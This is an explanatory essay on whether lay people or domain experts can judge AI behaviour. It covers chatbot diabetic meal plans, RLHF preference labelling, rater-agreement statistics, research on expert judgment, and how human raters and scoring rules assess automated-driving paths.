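# Lay and expert competence in judging AI behavior in everyday domains

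## What does judging an AI's behavior involve, and who counts as an expert?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on people to judge their systems' behavior. Some of these people are paid to compare answers or mark mistakes. Many more are users who press a thumbs-down button under a bad answer or take the wheel from a self-driving car. Most are lay judges, who have no professional training in the domain but often have years of everyday practice in it. A domain expert, such as a dietitian or a driving-safety engineer, has recognized training or a tested record in the domain. How much this difference matters depends on what the judge has to do and how the developer plans to use the verdict.

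Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a dinner plan for her father, who has type 2 diabetes. She knows that he hates fish and won't cook for an hour, and she can tell whether each dish is really a dinner. When registered dietitians reviewed the output of *MetaPlate* (2026), a tool that recommends meals to prevent high blood sugar, they complained of "a snack, not a meal" and of a plate with only meat and almonds. People can notice those problems without a degree. But the dietitians also complained of excessive carbohydrate restriction, which the daughter would probably miss because a plan with very little starch looks careful.

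The numbers are harder still to judge. Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, asked six versions of three chatbots for a three-day diabetic diet of 1,800 kcal a day, and compared the 18 daily menus with a dietitian's reference plan. On average the menus fell short by about 208 kcal, 77 g of carbohydrate and 10 g of fiber. The fiber gap is the least worrying, since the reference plan was very rich in fiber and five of the six versions still averaged more than the guideline minimum. The carbohydrate gap is more serious, because carbohydrate supplied roughly 35% of the energy, against the 45–60% that the team took from diabetes guidelines. The daughter couldn't rely on the totals printed with the menu to catch this. Two dietitians scored how well those totals matched the real ones, and gave five of the six versions 5 out of 10 or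 less. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well add up better, but she couldn't tell whether they did.

The same kind of mistake would be more dangerous if her father took insulin. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave four chatbots written descriptions of 124 meals. The chatbots' counts differed from the clinicians' by more than 10 g in 1.6% to 11.3% of meals, depending on the chatbot. For meals with over 50 g of carbohydrate, the worst chatbot was that far off in 45.8%. Nobody can see a 10 g difference in carbohydrate by looking at a plate, but a patient who doses insulin by too high a count risks dangerously low blood sugar, and too low a count leaves it high.

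### Four jobs

Researchers usually sort human feedback by its form. For instance, *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting feedback, distinguishes between scores, comparisons and demonstrations. Sorting feedback by what the judge must be able to do is more useful for assessing competence, and four jobs cover most practical cases.

Choosing the better of two outputs is the least demanding way to judge an AI's behavior. For example, a daughter might compare two dinner plans for her father and pick one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) argues that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The judgment is also only relative, so the daughter can correctly pick the better plan even if both are bad for her father.

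To find errors in a plan, a judge has to know what a sound plan contains, and a second plan doesn't supply that standard. Omissions are hard to notice without it because nothing on the page marks them. Most of the chatbots that Karakas and colleagues tested left out vitamin and mineral figures that the prompt had asked for. A dietitian looks for those figures, but a relative may not know that they belong in the plan.

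Live supervision adds time pressure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the person who steps in as both observing and demonstrating. If a kitchen robot leaves oil on too high a flame, for example, the supervisor must notice the mistake and do the right thing herself before the oil catches fire. Correcting the robot afterwards takes the same knowledge, but she doesn't have to act as quickly.

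Reporting outcomes takes the least training, and the lay person is often the only one there to do it. These outcomes might include whether he ate the dinner and what his glucose meter read two hours later. Identifying the cause is harder, since a high reading may come from the plan or from the biscuits he had at four o'clock. Some outcomes, such as kidney damage, appear too many years later for anyone to trace them to a menu.

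### From preference label to trained model

The first job is unusually important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model to produce what human raters score highly. Developers start with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. They have it write two answers to the same request, and a rater records which is better in what is called a preference label. Some interfaces offer a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers often reduce the rating to A or B before training.

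Next they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices. The LLM then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the LLM toward the kind of answer that scores well.

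The formula uses only the difference between two scores, and only the raters' choices determine that difference. Whether an answer is true can therefore affect the scores only through the raters' judgment. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, only better than the alternative shown.

AI models now supply some of these labels. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Developers with small budgets therefore start with AI labels, while leading laboratories still value human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. This understates the bias in human labels when people all hold the same wrong belief.

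### Taste, correctness and what a label is for

Lambert contrasts two short poems about a goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. Judging the poems is a matter of taste, so the user's preference is itself the standard. The question about the president has a correct answer regardless of what the user prefers, so the user can prefer a wrong one.

A dinner plan involves both taste and nutrition, and a single label combines the two judgments. If the daughter picks plan B because it includes lasagna, the reward model receives the same signal as if she had checked the carbohydrates.

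Whether that is a fault depends on what her label was meant to be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. On the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers did not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority model, raters have some right to decide because they represent the public, and their decision is binding whether or not it matches any independent truth. The table applies these models to the dinner plan.

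| What the label is | Who should give it | Does agreement among raters support it? | A question of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Does the plan fit the company's house style? |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the domain | Yes | Is this much carbohydrate right for this patient? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | No, real differences are part of the answer | Would most families call this a normal dinner? |
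| Exercise of authority | A random, representative group | No | Should a chatbot write diets for sick people at all? |

Developers have used more than one of these. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A well-briefed lay person can pass this test. But if the designers know nothing about diabetes, the raters reproduce that ignorance. An early Anthropic team instead let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as the evidence model.

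The popular argument for lay raters is that AI should reflect the values of ordinary people. This is a good argument for the last two rows of the table, but it doesn't apply to the second, where Coyne would put domain experts first and perhaps exclude everyone else. Some questions are hard to assign to a row. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne assigns the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on it to the authority model, because refusing to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy. The proposed remedy is to split the label into separate dimensions and recruit different raters for each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight each dimension gets.

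### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely, so asking for an expert's judgment only partly specifies who should judge. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning publications found by searching titles for terms such as "domain expert". They found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert in 51 of the publications, and in 29 they could not infer an obvious definition even from the context. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. In other cases, expertise meant a common human ability, such as picking up and holding objects to train a robot arm, which nearly everyone has. A title search does not give a fair sample of the field, but readers would expect papers with the word in their titles to define it.

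A later audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but any training for only 18.7%. A paper can also mention expertise without giving a criterion for it. When human coders independently read a separate, smaller set of papers, raters' expertise was among the items on which they agreed less. They rarely differed over plainly stated facts such as pay.

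Some teams do set criteria for who counts as an expert. For *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research code, each expert had to meet two of three conditions concerning degrees or publications, recent first-authored papers, and reviewing or similar standing. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the researchers served as the experts: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had studied the relevant frameworks for over a year. They mostly agreed with one another, but concluded that nobody should treat expert labels as ground truth, the standard for scoring judgments.

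Driving shows that expertise depends more on the question than on the person. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), 240 million people in the United States held a driver's license in 2024, or 87% of those aged 16 and over, and they drove an average of 13,735 miles each. A license certifies that someone passed a driving test, and education or certification is among the most common grounds for calling someone an expert in the papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed. Taken literally, that standard makes most American adults driving experts. They are experts on some questions, such as whether a self-driving car braked later than a person would have. But driving tests don't cover how often a given maneuver ends in a crash over millions of miles, which is a question for safety engineers.

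### Missed errors, false alarms and agreement

Suppose a dietitian has established that 20 of 100 dinner plans contain a serious error and the other 80 are sound. Ana, a lay judge, flags 18 plans, of which 12 are bad and six are sound. She therefore misses eight of the 20 bad plans (40%) and raises false alarms about six of the 80 sound ones (7.5%). She is right about 86 of the 100 plans, but a judge who approves everything would be right about 80. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since a false alarm wastes a decent dinner while a missed error means a bad one gets served.

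The dietitian's verdict serves here as ground truth, but real standards are rarely so reliable. When Zagaroli and colleagues reviewed 30 apparent errors by ChatGPT, they noted possible inconsistencies in the clinicians' own figures in some cases.

Often there is no such standard to hand, and researchers fall back on inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict. Ben, a second lay judge, also flags 18 plans: the same 12 bad ones, three of Ana's false alarms and three of his own. Their verdicts match on 94 plans. Two people who each flagged 18 plans at random would already match on about 70.5% of them, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

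kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.80.

By convention that is a strong result. But suppose the eight bad plans that both of them passed all rely on honey, and Ana and Ben both believe that honey, being natural, does not raise blood sugar. They agree perfectly on those eight plans and are both wrong, and ten more raters with the same belief would vote the same way. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) give a classroom example in *Modernizing Ground Truth*. Observers who equate engagement with raising a hand can agree very well while all overlooking the quiet student who is paying close attention.

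*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an AI judge with two panels of people who had rated the same items. The judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. Each panel was consistent within itself, with reliability of 0.79 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the reliability figures did not reveal the problem. The comparison used a single dataset and does not show which panel was right, if either was.

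Kappa can mislead in the other direction too. If Ana and Ben each flag only five plans, two of them the same, they again match on 94 plans, but kappa drops to 0.37. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raters matched more than 85% of the time, while a chance-corrected measure stayed below 0.45. Raters who look for rare, serious mistakes are likely to see similar figures. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) advises researchers to publish confidence intervals and examine where raters disagree, which helps with the unstable numbers but not with the problem in the honey example.

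Checking whether the labels are correct requires comparing them with evidence other than the raters' judgments. Thomas and colleagues recommend testing whether labels predict the outcome people care about. Ana and Ben could use a glucose meter. If readings are repeatedly high after the dinners with honey, they have reason to doubt their verdict, even though they always agreed on it.

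## What makes a task one that ordinary people can judge?

Ana and Ben could discover their mistake about honey because a glucose meter would give them a reading within hours. Without the meter, they could rate dinner plans for years and become more confident without getting any better at it. Psychologists who study expertise have long asked when experience improves judgment and when it only raises confidence. In their answers, the task matters at least as much as the person.

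### Tasks that reward experience

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why decision researchers kept finding that experts were biased, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts outdid novices at nearly everything. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the people they had studied. The decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts on static problems, such as physicists.

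In the evidence that Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers performed poorly despite long experience. Prestige was no guide to performance in these occupations, since livestock judges did better than court judges. People judge better when the task repeats, the thing they are judging does not change, and they can find out whether they were right. A grain inspector's work meets all three conditions. An admissions officer has to predict what a teenager will do over four years, and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

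Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the situation must offer valid cues, meaning things a person can perceive that are reliably connected with what she is trying to judge. Second, she must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that the second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein held opposite views of intuition and had expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed, even though Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure and Kahneman had studied confident professionals who were wrong.

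Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't describe how they knew. A stock trader has no comparable cue, because any public sign that a share was about to rise would already have raised its price.

Ordinary people meet the same conditions many times a day. Kahneman and Klein note that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. Similarly, drivers learn how early to brake for a red light, cooks learn what burning onions smell like, and parents learn what a feverish forehead feels like. People acquire these uncertified skills the same way the nurses acquired theirs.

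Such skills are narrow, however. A few of the nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with years of experience on an adult ward could have misjudged a newborn. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. I see no reason to expect everyday skill to be less uneven.

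Where these conditions aren't met, experts may be no better than anyone else. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts over many years and found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Matching an expert at such a task doesn't show that a lay judge is competent. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, an experiment comparing experts with novices, starts from the idea that the expert's advantage is largest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. On a complex, moderately structured problem, the experts looked at fewer pieces of information, chose more informative ones and made more accurate judgments. So when researchers report that lay people and experts did equally well, readers need to know whether the task was easy for both groups or too hard for either.

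People can also learn the wrong lesson from plentiful feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York hospital physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. Hogarth calls a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind one, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect each outcome with the judgment that led to it.

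A judge can tell whether her experience is a reliable guide by comparing the cases she learned from with the cases she now has to judge. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have performed. Users of AI systems face similar gaps. After one bad trip, a user may give up on a chatbot's travel advice and never find out that it was usually sound. Another may spend a year learning how a model behaves, only for the company to replace it. A supervisor who takes over whenever she feels uneasy can't learn how often the system would have worked without her help. More experience of the same kind doesn't necessarily fill these gaps, because it leaves out the same cases.

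### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a model that separates the judge's part in an accurate judgment from the task's part. Suppose a supermarket robot picks melons for online orders, and Nina, a customer, scores each melon for sweetness before she cuts it. She can't taste sugar through the rind, so she relies on three cues: the smell, the weight and the color of the patch where the melon lay on the ground. Brunswik's model describes both her score and the melon's real sweetness as weighted sums of the same cues:

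Nina's score = b₁ × smell + b₂ × weight + b₃ × color + error

measured sugar = c₁ × smell + c₂ × weight + c₃ × color + error

Nina sees the sugar through the cues, as if through a lens. Her accuracy, which researchers call achievement, is the correlation between her scores and the measured sugar. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In its simplified form, the lens model equation is

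achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ.

G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when Nina gives the cues about the right weights. Rₑ is how well the cues predict the sugar when given the best weights. Rₛ is how well Nina's formula predicts her scores, and it falls when she scores similar melons differently from day to day. The full equation adds C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²), where C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. That term is zero if Nina's judgment contains no useful information beyond the weighted cues.

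Suppose G is 0.9, Rₛ is 0.8 and, because the cues are informative about sweetness, Rₑ is 0.9. Nina's achievement is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. Now the supermarket asks her which melons carry the most pesticide residue. She is just as careful and weights the cues just as well, but smell, weight and color have little to do with residue, so Rₑ is 0.2. Her achievement falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14.

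Even if Nina became flawless, with G and Rₛ both at 1, she would reach only 0.2. Neither training nor better pay can raise that limit while she works from those cues, and an agronomist using only the same cues has the same limit. The agronomist becomes useful once she has another cue, such as a laboratory report.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered results for 259 tasks of this kind from 78 papers; the version published in 2008 has 249. Mean achievement across the 259 tasks was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rₑ at 0.79 and Rₛ at 0.80. People matched the right weights less well when they had more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with two or three). All the field studies had more than three cues.

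Inconsistency reduces accuracy more than one might expect. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though it only applied the clinician's own policy in the same way every time.

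Across the whole collection, experts were no more accurate than novices, but the experts' tasks were less predictable on average. Because the comparison is across different tasks, it can't show how a lay person and an expert would do on the same one. After adjusting for the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently but were no better at giving cues the right weights. The leftover term C was also larger for experts (0.17 against 0.03), perhaps because they used cues or combinations of cues that the researchers' formulas left out.

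The findings on feedback fit Kahneman and Klein's account less well. In studies with practice, people had about 100 trials on average and raised their achievement by 0.18. But Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgment improved their performance. Telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help them apply the right weights consistently.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile because a single outcome can be hard to interpret. If a fragrant melon turns out bland, Nina may have overrated smell, or she may just have had bad luck. Earlier research had found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal, and a single outcome in a noisy task is rarely unequivocal. Nina would probably learn more from a grower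 who told her which cues to trust than from tasting another dozen melons.

### Qualities that use does not reveal

Economists reached a similar distinction by asking what buyers can find out. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which they understand only after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality may remain hidden even after use. Classifying qualities is more useful here than classifying goods, because one melon can have all three kinds. Nina can see its size in the shop and taste its sweetness at home, but she will never find out about the pesticide used on it.

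Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). In the first, the buyer knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it. For example, tuna caught without harming dolphins tastes like any other tuna. In the second, she can see how well the product or service works for her, but not whether it was the one she needed. For example, a car owner can tell that her car runs again, but not whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox.

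Unnecessary work, as in the gearbox example, is the easier problem to overlook because the user sees a real success. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, stress that customers can often tell that a service was sufficient but not that it was necessary. If an AI agent fixes a slow laptop by wiping the disk and reinstalling everything, the owner may happily give the agent five stars, even though a technician might have fixed the problem by deleting one program.

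Field evidence suggests that this ignorance harms customers. In an experiment in Athens that Chiu and Karni cite, taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours, even though those passengers could all tell whether they had arrived. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. That comparison is weaker evidence, since doctors may differ from their patients in health or in their willingness to have surgery. The sellers in both examples also gain from the customer's ignorance, and an AI system may not have that motive. But a customer who can't recognize an unnecessary repair will miss it whether it was a mistake or fraud.

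A measuring device can turn a credence quality into an experience quality. Before people with diabetes had meters at home, they mostly could not tell how a dinner affected their blood sugar. Now they can measure it after eating, though they still cannot judge for themselves how the same diet affects their kidneys.

### Judging and doing

Lambert claims that people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, and this is a major reason for using human raters. The claim often holds in everyday life. A diner who has never made a bisque can tell when one is too salty, and her opinion is useful because the soup is meant for people like her to enjoy.

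Kahneman and Klein give a purer example from a word test, which asks for a single word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find the answer quickly, but almost everyone accepts *sky* on hearing it. The gap between finding the answer and recognizing it is so wide because people can check *sky* against words they already know, namely *skydive*, *skylight* and *skyrocket*. The diner's own taste gives her a similar standard.

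Without such a standard, checking work can take as much knowledge as producing it. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter into Japanese but can't read Japanese can't judge the translation himself. A judge who looks for omissions has much the same problem. The diner who can taste the salt may not know why the bisque split or whether the kitchen cooled the stock safely.

People can judge some answers only after someone explains them. Chess grandmasters, for example, sometimes can't find a move that Garry Kasparov saw at once, but can recognize that it is right when someone leads them through it. An explanation helps in this way only if the person knows enough to follow each step and notice a bad one. A beginner would have to take the same move on trust.

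An easy check helps only if people make it. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that this makes the total $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Yet about half of the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did around 90% at somewhat less selective ones. These students could have checked their answer but didn't, because it felt right. A fluent AI answer can presumably feel right in the same way to a rater who has fifty more to judge.

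### How well people know what they can judge

None of this would matter much if people could reliably tell when a question was beyond their competence and hand it to someone else, but Kahneman and Klein doubt that they can. People have no inner signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a guess, and their confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is. Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each one, and he still felt this after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless.

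Familiarity with everyday things can also make people overrate how well they understand them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of things such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying. This "illusion of explanatory depth" was much weaker for facts and procedures, so people may judge fairly well whether they know how to do something while overrating their grasp of why it works. This is a concern if users are expected to diagnose the cause of an AI's mistake.

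The best-known evidence comes from Kruger and Dunning (1999), though it is more contested. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, they gave students tests of humor, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. To explain this, Kruger and Dunning proposed that people need much the same skill to recognize good work as to produce it, so those who lack the skill can't see that they lack it.

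Critics reply that the pattern could arise without such blindness. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile by definition. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25, which looks much like a special failing of the unskilled. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested 929 people with methods meant to avoid this problem. Low scorers on an intelligence test were no worse than others at estimating their own intelligence, once the analysis allowed for a general tendency to guess high and for ordinary noise.

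I find the critics persuasive about the mechanism, but even if they are right, a developer can't identify good raters by asking them how competent they are, because people at every level of skill would give similar estimates of themselves. A short test on items with known answers would be far more informative.

Professionals can also misjudge the limits of their expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed and wrongly assume that she can also tell whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein think that weather forecasters and engineers are better at declining questions outside their field because they have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Few people who rate chatbot answers work under those conditions.

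### Four tests

Lay people judge some mistakes in cooking or driving better than others, so it makes more sense to ask four questions about each kind of mistake than to ask whether they can judge the whole domain.

1. Is the error perceptible? The judge needs a cue that she can see, hear, taste or read and that is connected with the error. In the lens model, this is the question of whether Rₑ is high for the cues she actually has.

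2. Does feedback come soon? If the outcome arrives years later, or could have had several other causes, experience will teach her little. A quick but misleading result can be worse than none, as the typhoid patients found.

3. Is the failure common enough to learn from? Weather forecasters predict ordinary rain better than hail. If an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, a person who uses it three times a day will meet that mistake about once in nine years. In the meantime, she will gather thousands of reasons to trust it.

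4. Does the judge have time to act? Someone who rates a written plan can take all evening over it, so this test matters mainly for live supervision. The fire commanders whom Klein studied could act fast because they usually recognized a workable option straight away, after more than a decade of real and imagined fires. A person without that store of patterns has to reason the problem through while the fire spreads.

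A judge can't detect a mistake that fails the first test until someone gives her an instrument or a new cue, and an expert with the same information may do no better. When feedback is slow or failures are rare, she may still be able to learn from people who have seen more cases. Researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses to identify their cues, then used those cues in a training program so that new nurses could learn the early signs of infection without first having to see many sick babies.

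## Can ordinary drivers tell safe automated driving from unsafe?

Driving experience teaches people to notice danger early. Psychologists measure this skill, known as hazard perception, by showing people film shot from a driver's seat and asking them to press a button as soon as they see trouble developing, such as a ball rolling out from between parked cars. Learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass a test of this kind since 2002. In their research review, *Drivers' Hazard Perception Ability*, Horswill and McKenna (2004) found that experienced drivers generally react sooner than novices and that drivers who react slowly tend to have worse crash records.

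Experience is a poor guide to one's own driving skill. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. Among the Americans, 93% put themselves in the more skillful half, as did 69% of the Swedes. Some may have been right by their own standards, since a cautious driver and a quick one can each value their own strength most. But crashes are so rare that a mediocre driver gets nearly the same feedback as a good one, and has little reason to revise a flattering opinion.

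### Predicting a machine's mistakes

In a hazard-perception test, the danger usually comes from other people, whose behavior drivers have spent years learning to predict. An automated car also makes its own mistakes, which may look different. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 clips, posted online by drivers, of cars making minor errors while driving themselves. The cars weaved in their lanes, took the wrong fork or braked hard for an obstacle at the last moment.

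The researchers picked 40 of these clips and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the error, which they took to be the time a driver needs to perceive and judge a risk. They then recruited licensed drivers online, nearly all with more than three years' experience, and showed each of them one clip. Only 61 of the 189 people who saw a shortened clip (32%) expected anything to go wrong. On a seven-point scale, the people who saw a shortened clip rated the risk at 4.01 on average, compared with 4.61 among those who saw the error. Their ratings depended more on how bad an accident would be than on how likely it was.

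Xiang and colleagues' results don't show that drivers miss two-thirds of an automated car's errors. Every shortened clip led up to an error, so a viewer who predicted trouble every time would have had a perfect score. Without clips of uneventful driving, we can't tell how many false alarms the 61 viewers would have raised. Some of the errors may also have given no warning. For example, the road ahead looks the same whether a car is about to take the right exit or the wrong one. The study didn't test engineers, who might have done no better with the same clips.

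One cue did seem to help. When the display showed that the car was misreading the lane lines, viewers rated the chance of an emergency at 4.78, compared with 3.94 when the display showed nothing abnormal. Ordinary driving doesn't teach people to watch for this, because ordinary cars have no such display. The viewers also watched only 30 seconds of film, whereas the owner of such a car has to stay attentive for hours.

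### Scoring a planned path

Developers also ask people to judge driving that hasn't happened, by showing them a path that a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next, has proposed for a recorded scene. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a set of difficult scenes for this purpose. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car.

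For some of these scenes, an AI model proposes up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Software narrows them to about a dozen, and a trained rater picks three different paths, at least one of them good. Unlike a driver, the rater can play the recording forward to see how each path would have fitted with what the other road users did next.

Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 points for each major infraction (unsafe driving, illegal driving or a late reaction) and 1 point each for needless braking and inefficient progress. The deductions add up, and a rater may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

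Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path. But under their rules, read literally, a path whose only fault is being unsafe scores 8. A path that ends in a collision will often also involve a late reaction or a traffic offense, but even with all three major deductions it scores 4 unless the rater uses her discretion. It is also unclear how expert the raters are, because Xu and colleagues call them "expert labelers" in one place and "trained human raters" in another, and don't give their qualifications.

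A program, rather than a person, scores a new planner's path by comparing it with the three rated paths at three and five seconds. The new path gets the highest score that its closeness to any of them earns. At speeds above about 25 mph, it can be 1.8 m to the side of a rated path after five seconds, or 7.2 m ahead or behind, without losing points. Beyond those distances, the score falls quickly to a minimum of 4. Since 1.8 m is about the width of a car, a planner could in principle get full marks for a path that hits a cyclist whom the rated path just misses. Developers use this score, called the Rater Feedback Score, to rank planners, and one planner, Poutine, was also trained with it as the reward.

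### The FluidTest study

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, suspected that this score failed to reveal dangerous driving. They took 151 of Waymo's scenes and drew two paths on the camera images, the planner's and a reference path that they call the expert trajectory. Annotators then said whether the planner's path added any danger that the reference path didn't have, and could answer "not sure". The full method, FluidTest, also uses AI models to sort the dangers into 32 types.

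Three researchers on the project and two outsiders labeled the paths from the team's own version of Poutine. The researchers' labels overlapped by 79%, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71. The outsiders were less consistent. According to Sun and colleagues, they had trouble reconstructing the car's motion from a path drawn on an image, which made it harder for them to anticipate what would happen next.

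Two outsiders are far too few to represent ordinary drivers, and the display may have caused their difficulty. On a real road, a driver feels her speed and watches the gaps close. The annotators had only a colored line and one second of playback from before the critical moment, and had to imagine the rest. An excellent driver could still be bad at this task.

Training may explain the gap better than driving knowledge or the display. In an appendix, the team reports that only one of the three researchers had direct knowledge of the labeling rules. The other two at first produced labels nearly as noisy as the outsiders' but improved after the team added more worked examples to the instructions. The team didn't have time to train the outsiders the same way, and warns against concluding that non-researchers can't do the job.

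The researchers may also have agreed with one another because they had learned the same mistakes from the same examples. Some disagreements were over things any driver might get wrong in a hurry. A few annotators thought a road was one-way, so they saw nothing wrong with drifting left. Others missed a slight drift toward some traffic cones because they hadn't used the magnifier. Labeling another planner's paths took a median of about five seconds per scene.

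The study's most striking result concerns Waymo's scores. Even in the top band of the Rater Feedback Score, 40% of the paths added a threat. The figure is rough, because the team divided 151 scenes into ten bands, which makes an average of about 15 scenes per planner in each. But three examples with a perfect 10 help to explain it:

- A planner failed to yield to a cyclist. So did the path to which a Waymo rater had given 10 points, while the reference path yielded.
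- A planner crept into an intersection with crossing traffic. Again the top-rated path did the same, while on the reference path the car stayed still.
- A planner headed for the edge of the road during a left turn. The top-rated path made the turn properly, but the program still gave the planner full marks.

The formula was at fault in the third case, since no rater had approved a path like that. The first two cases are more relevant here because trained raters had given full marks to behavior that the FluidTest annotators considered dangerous.

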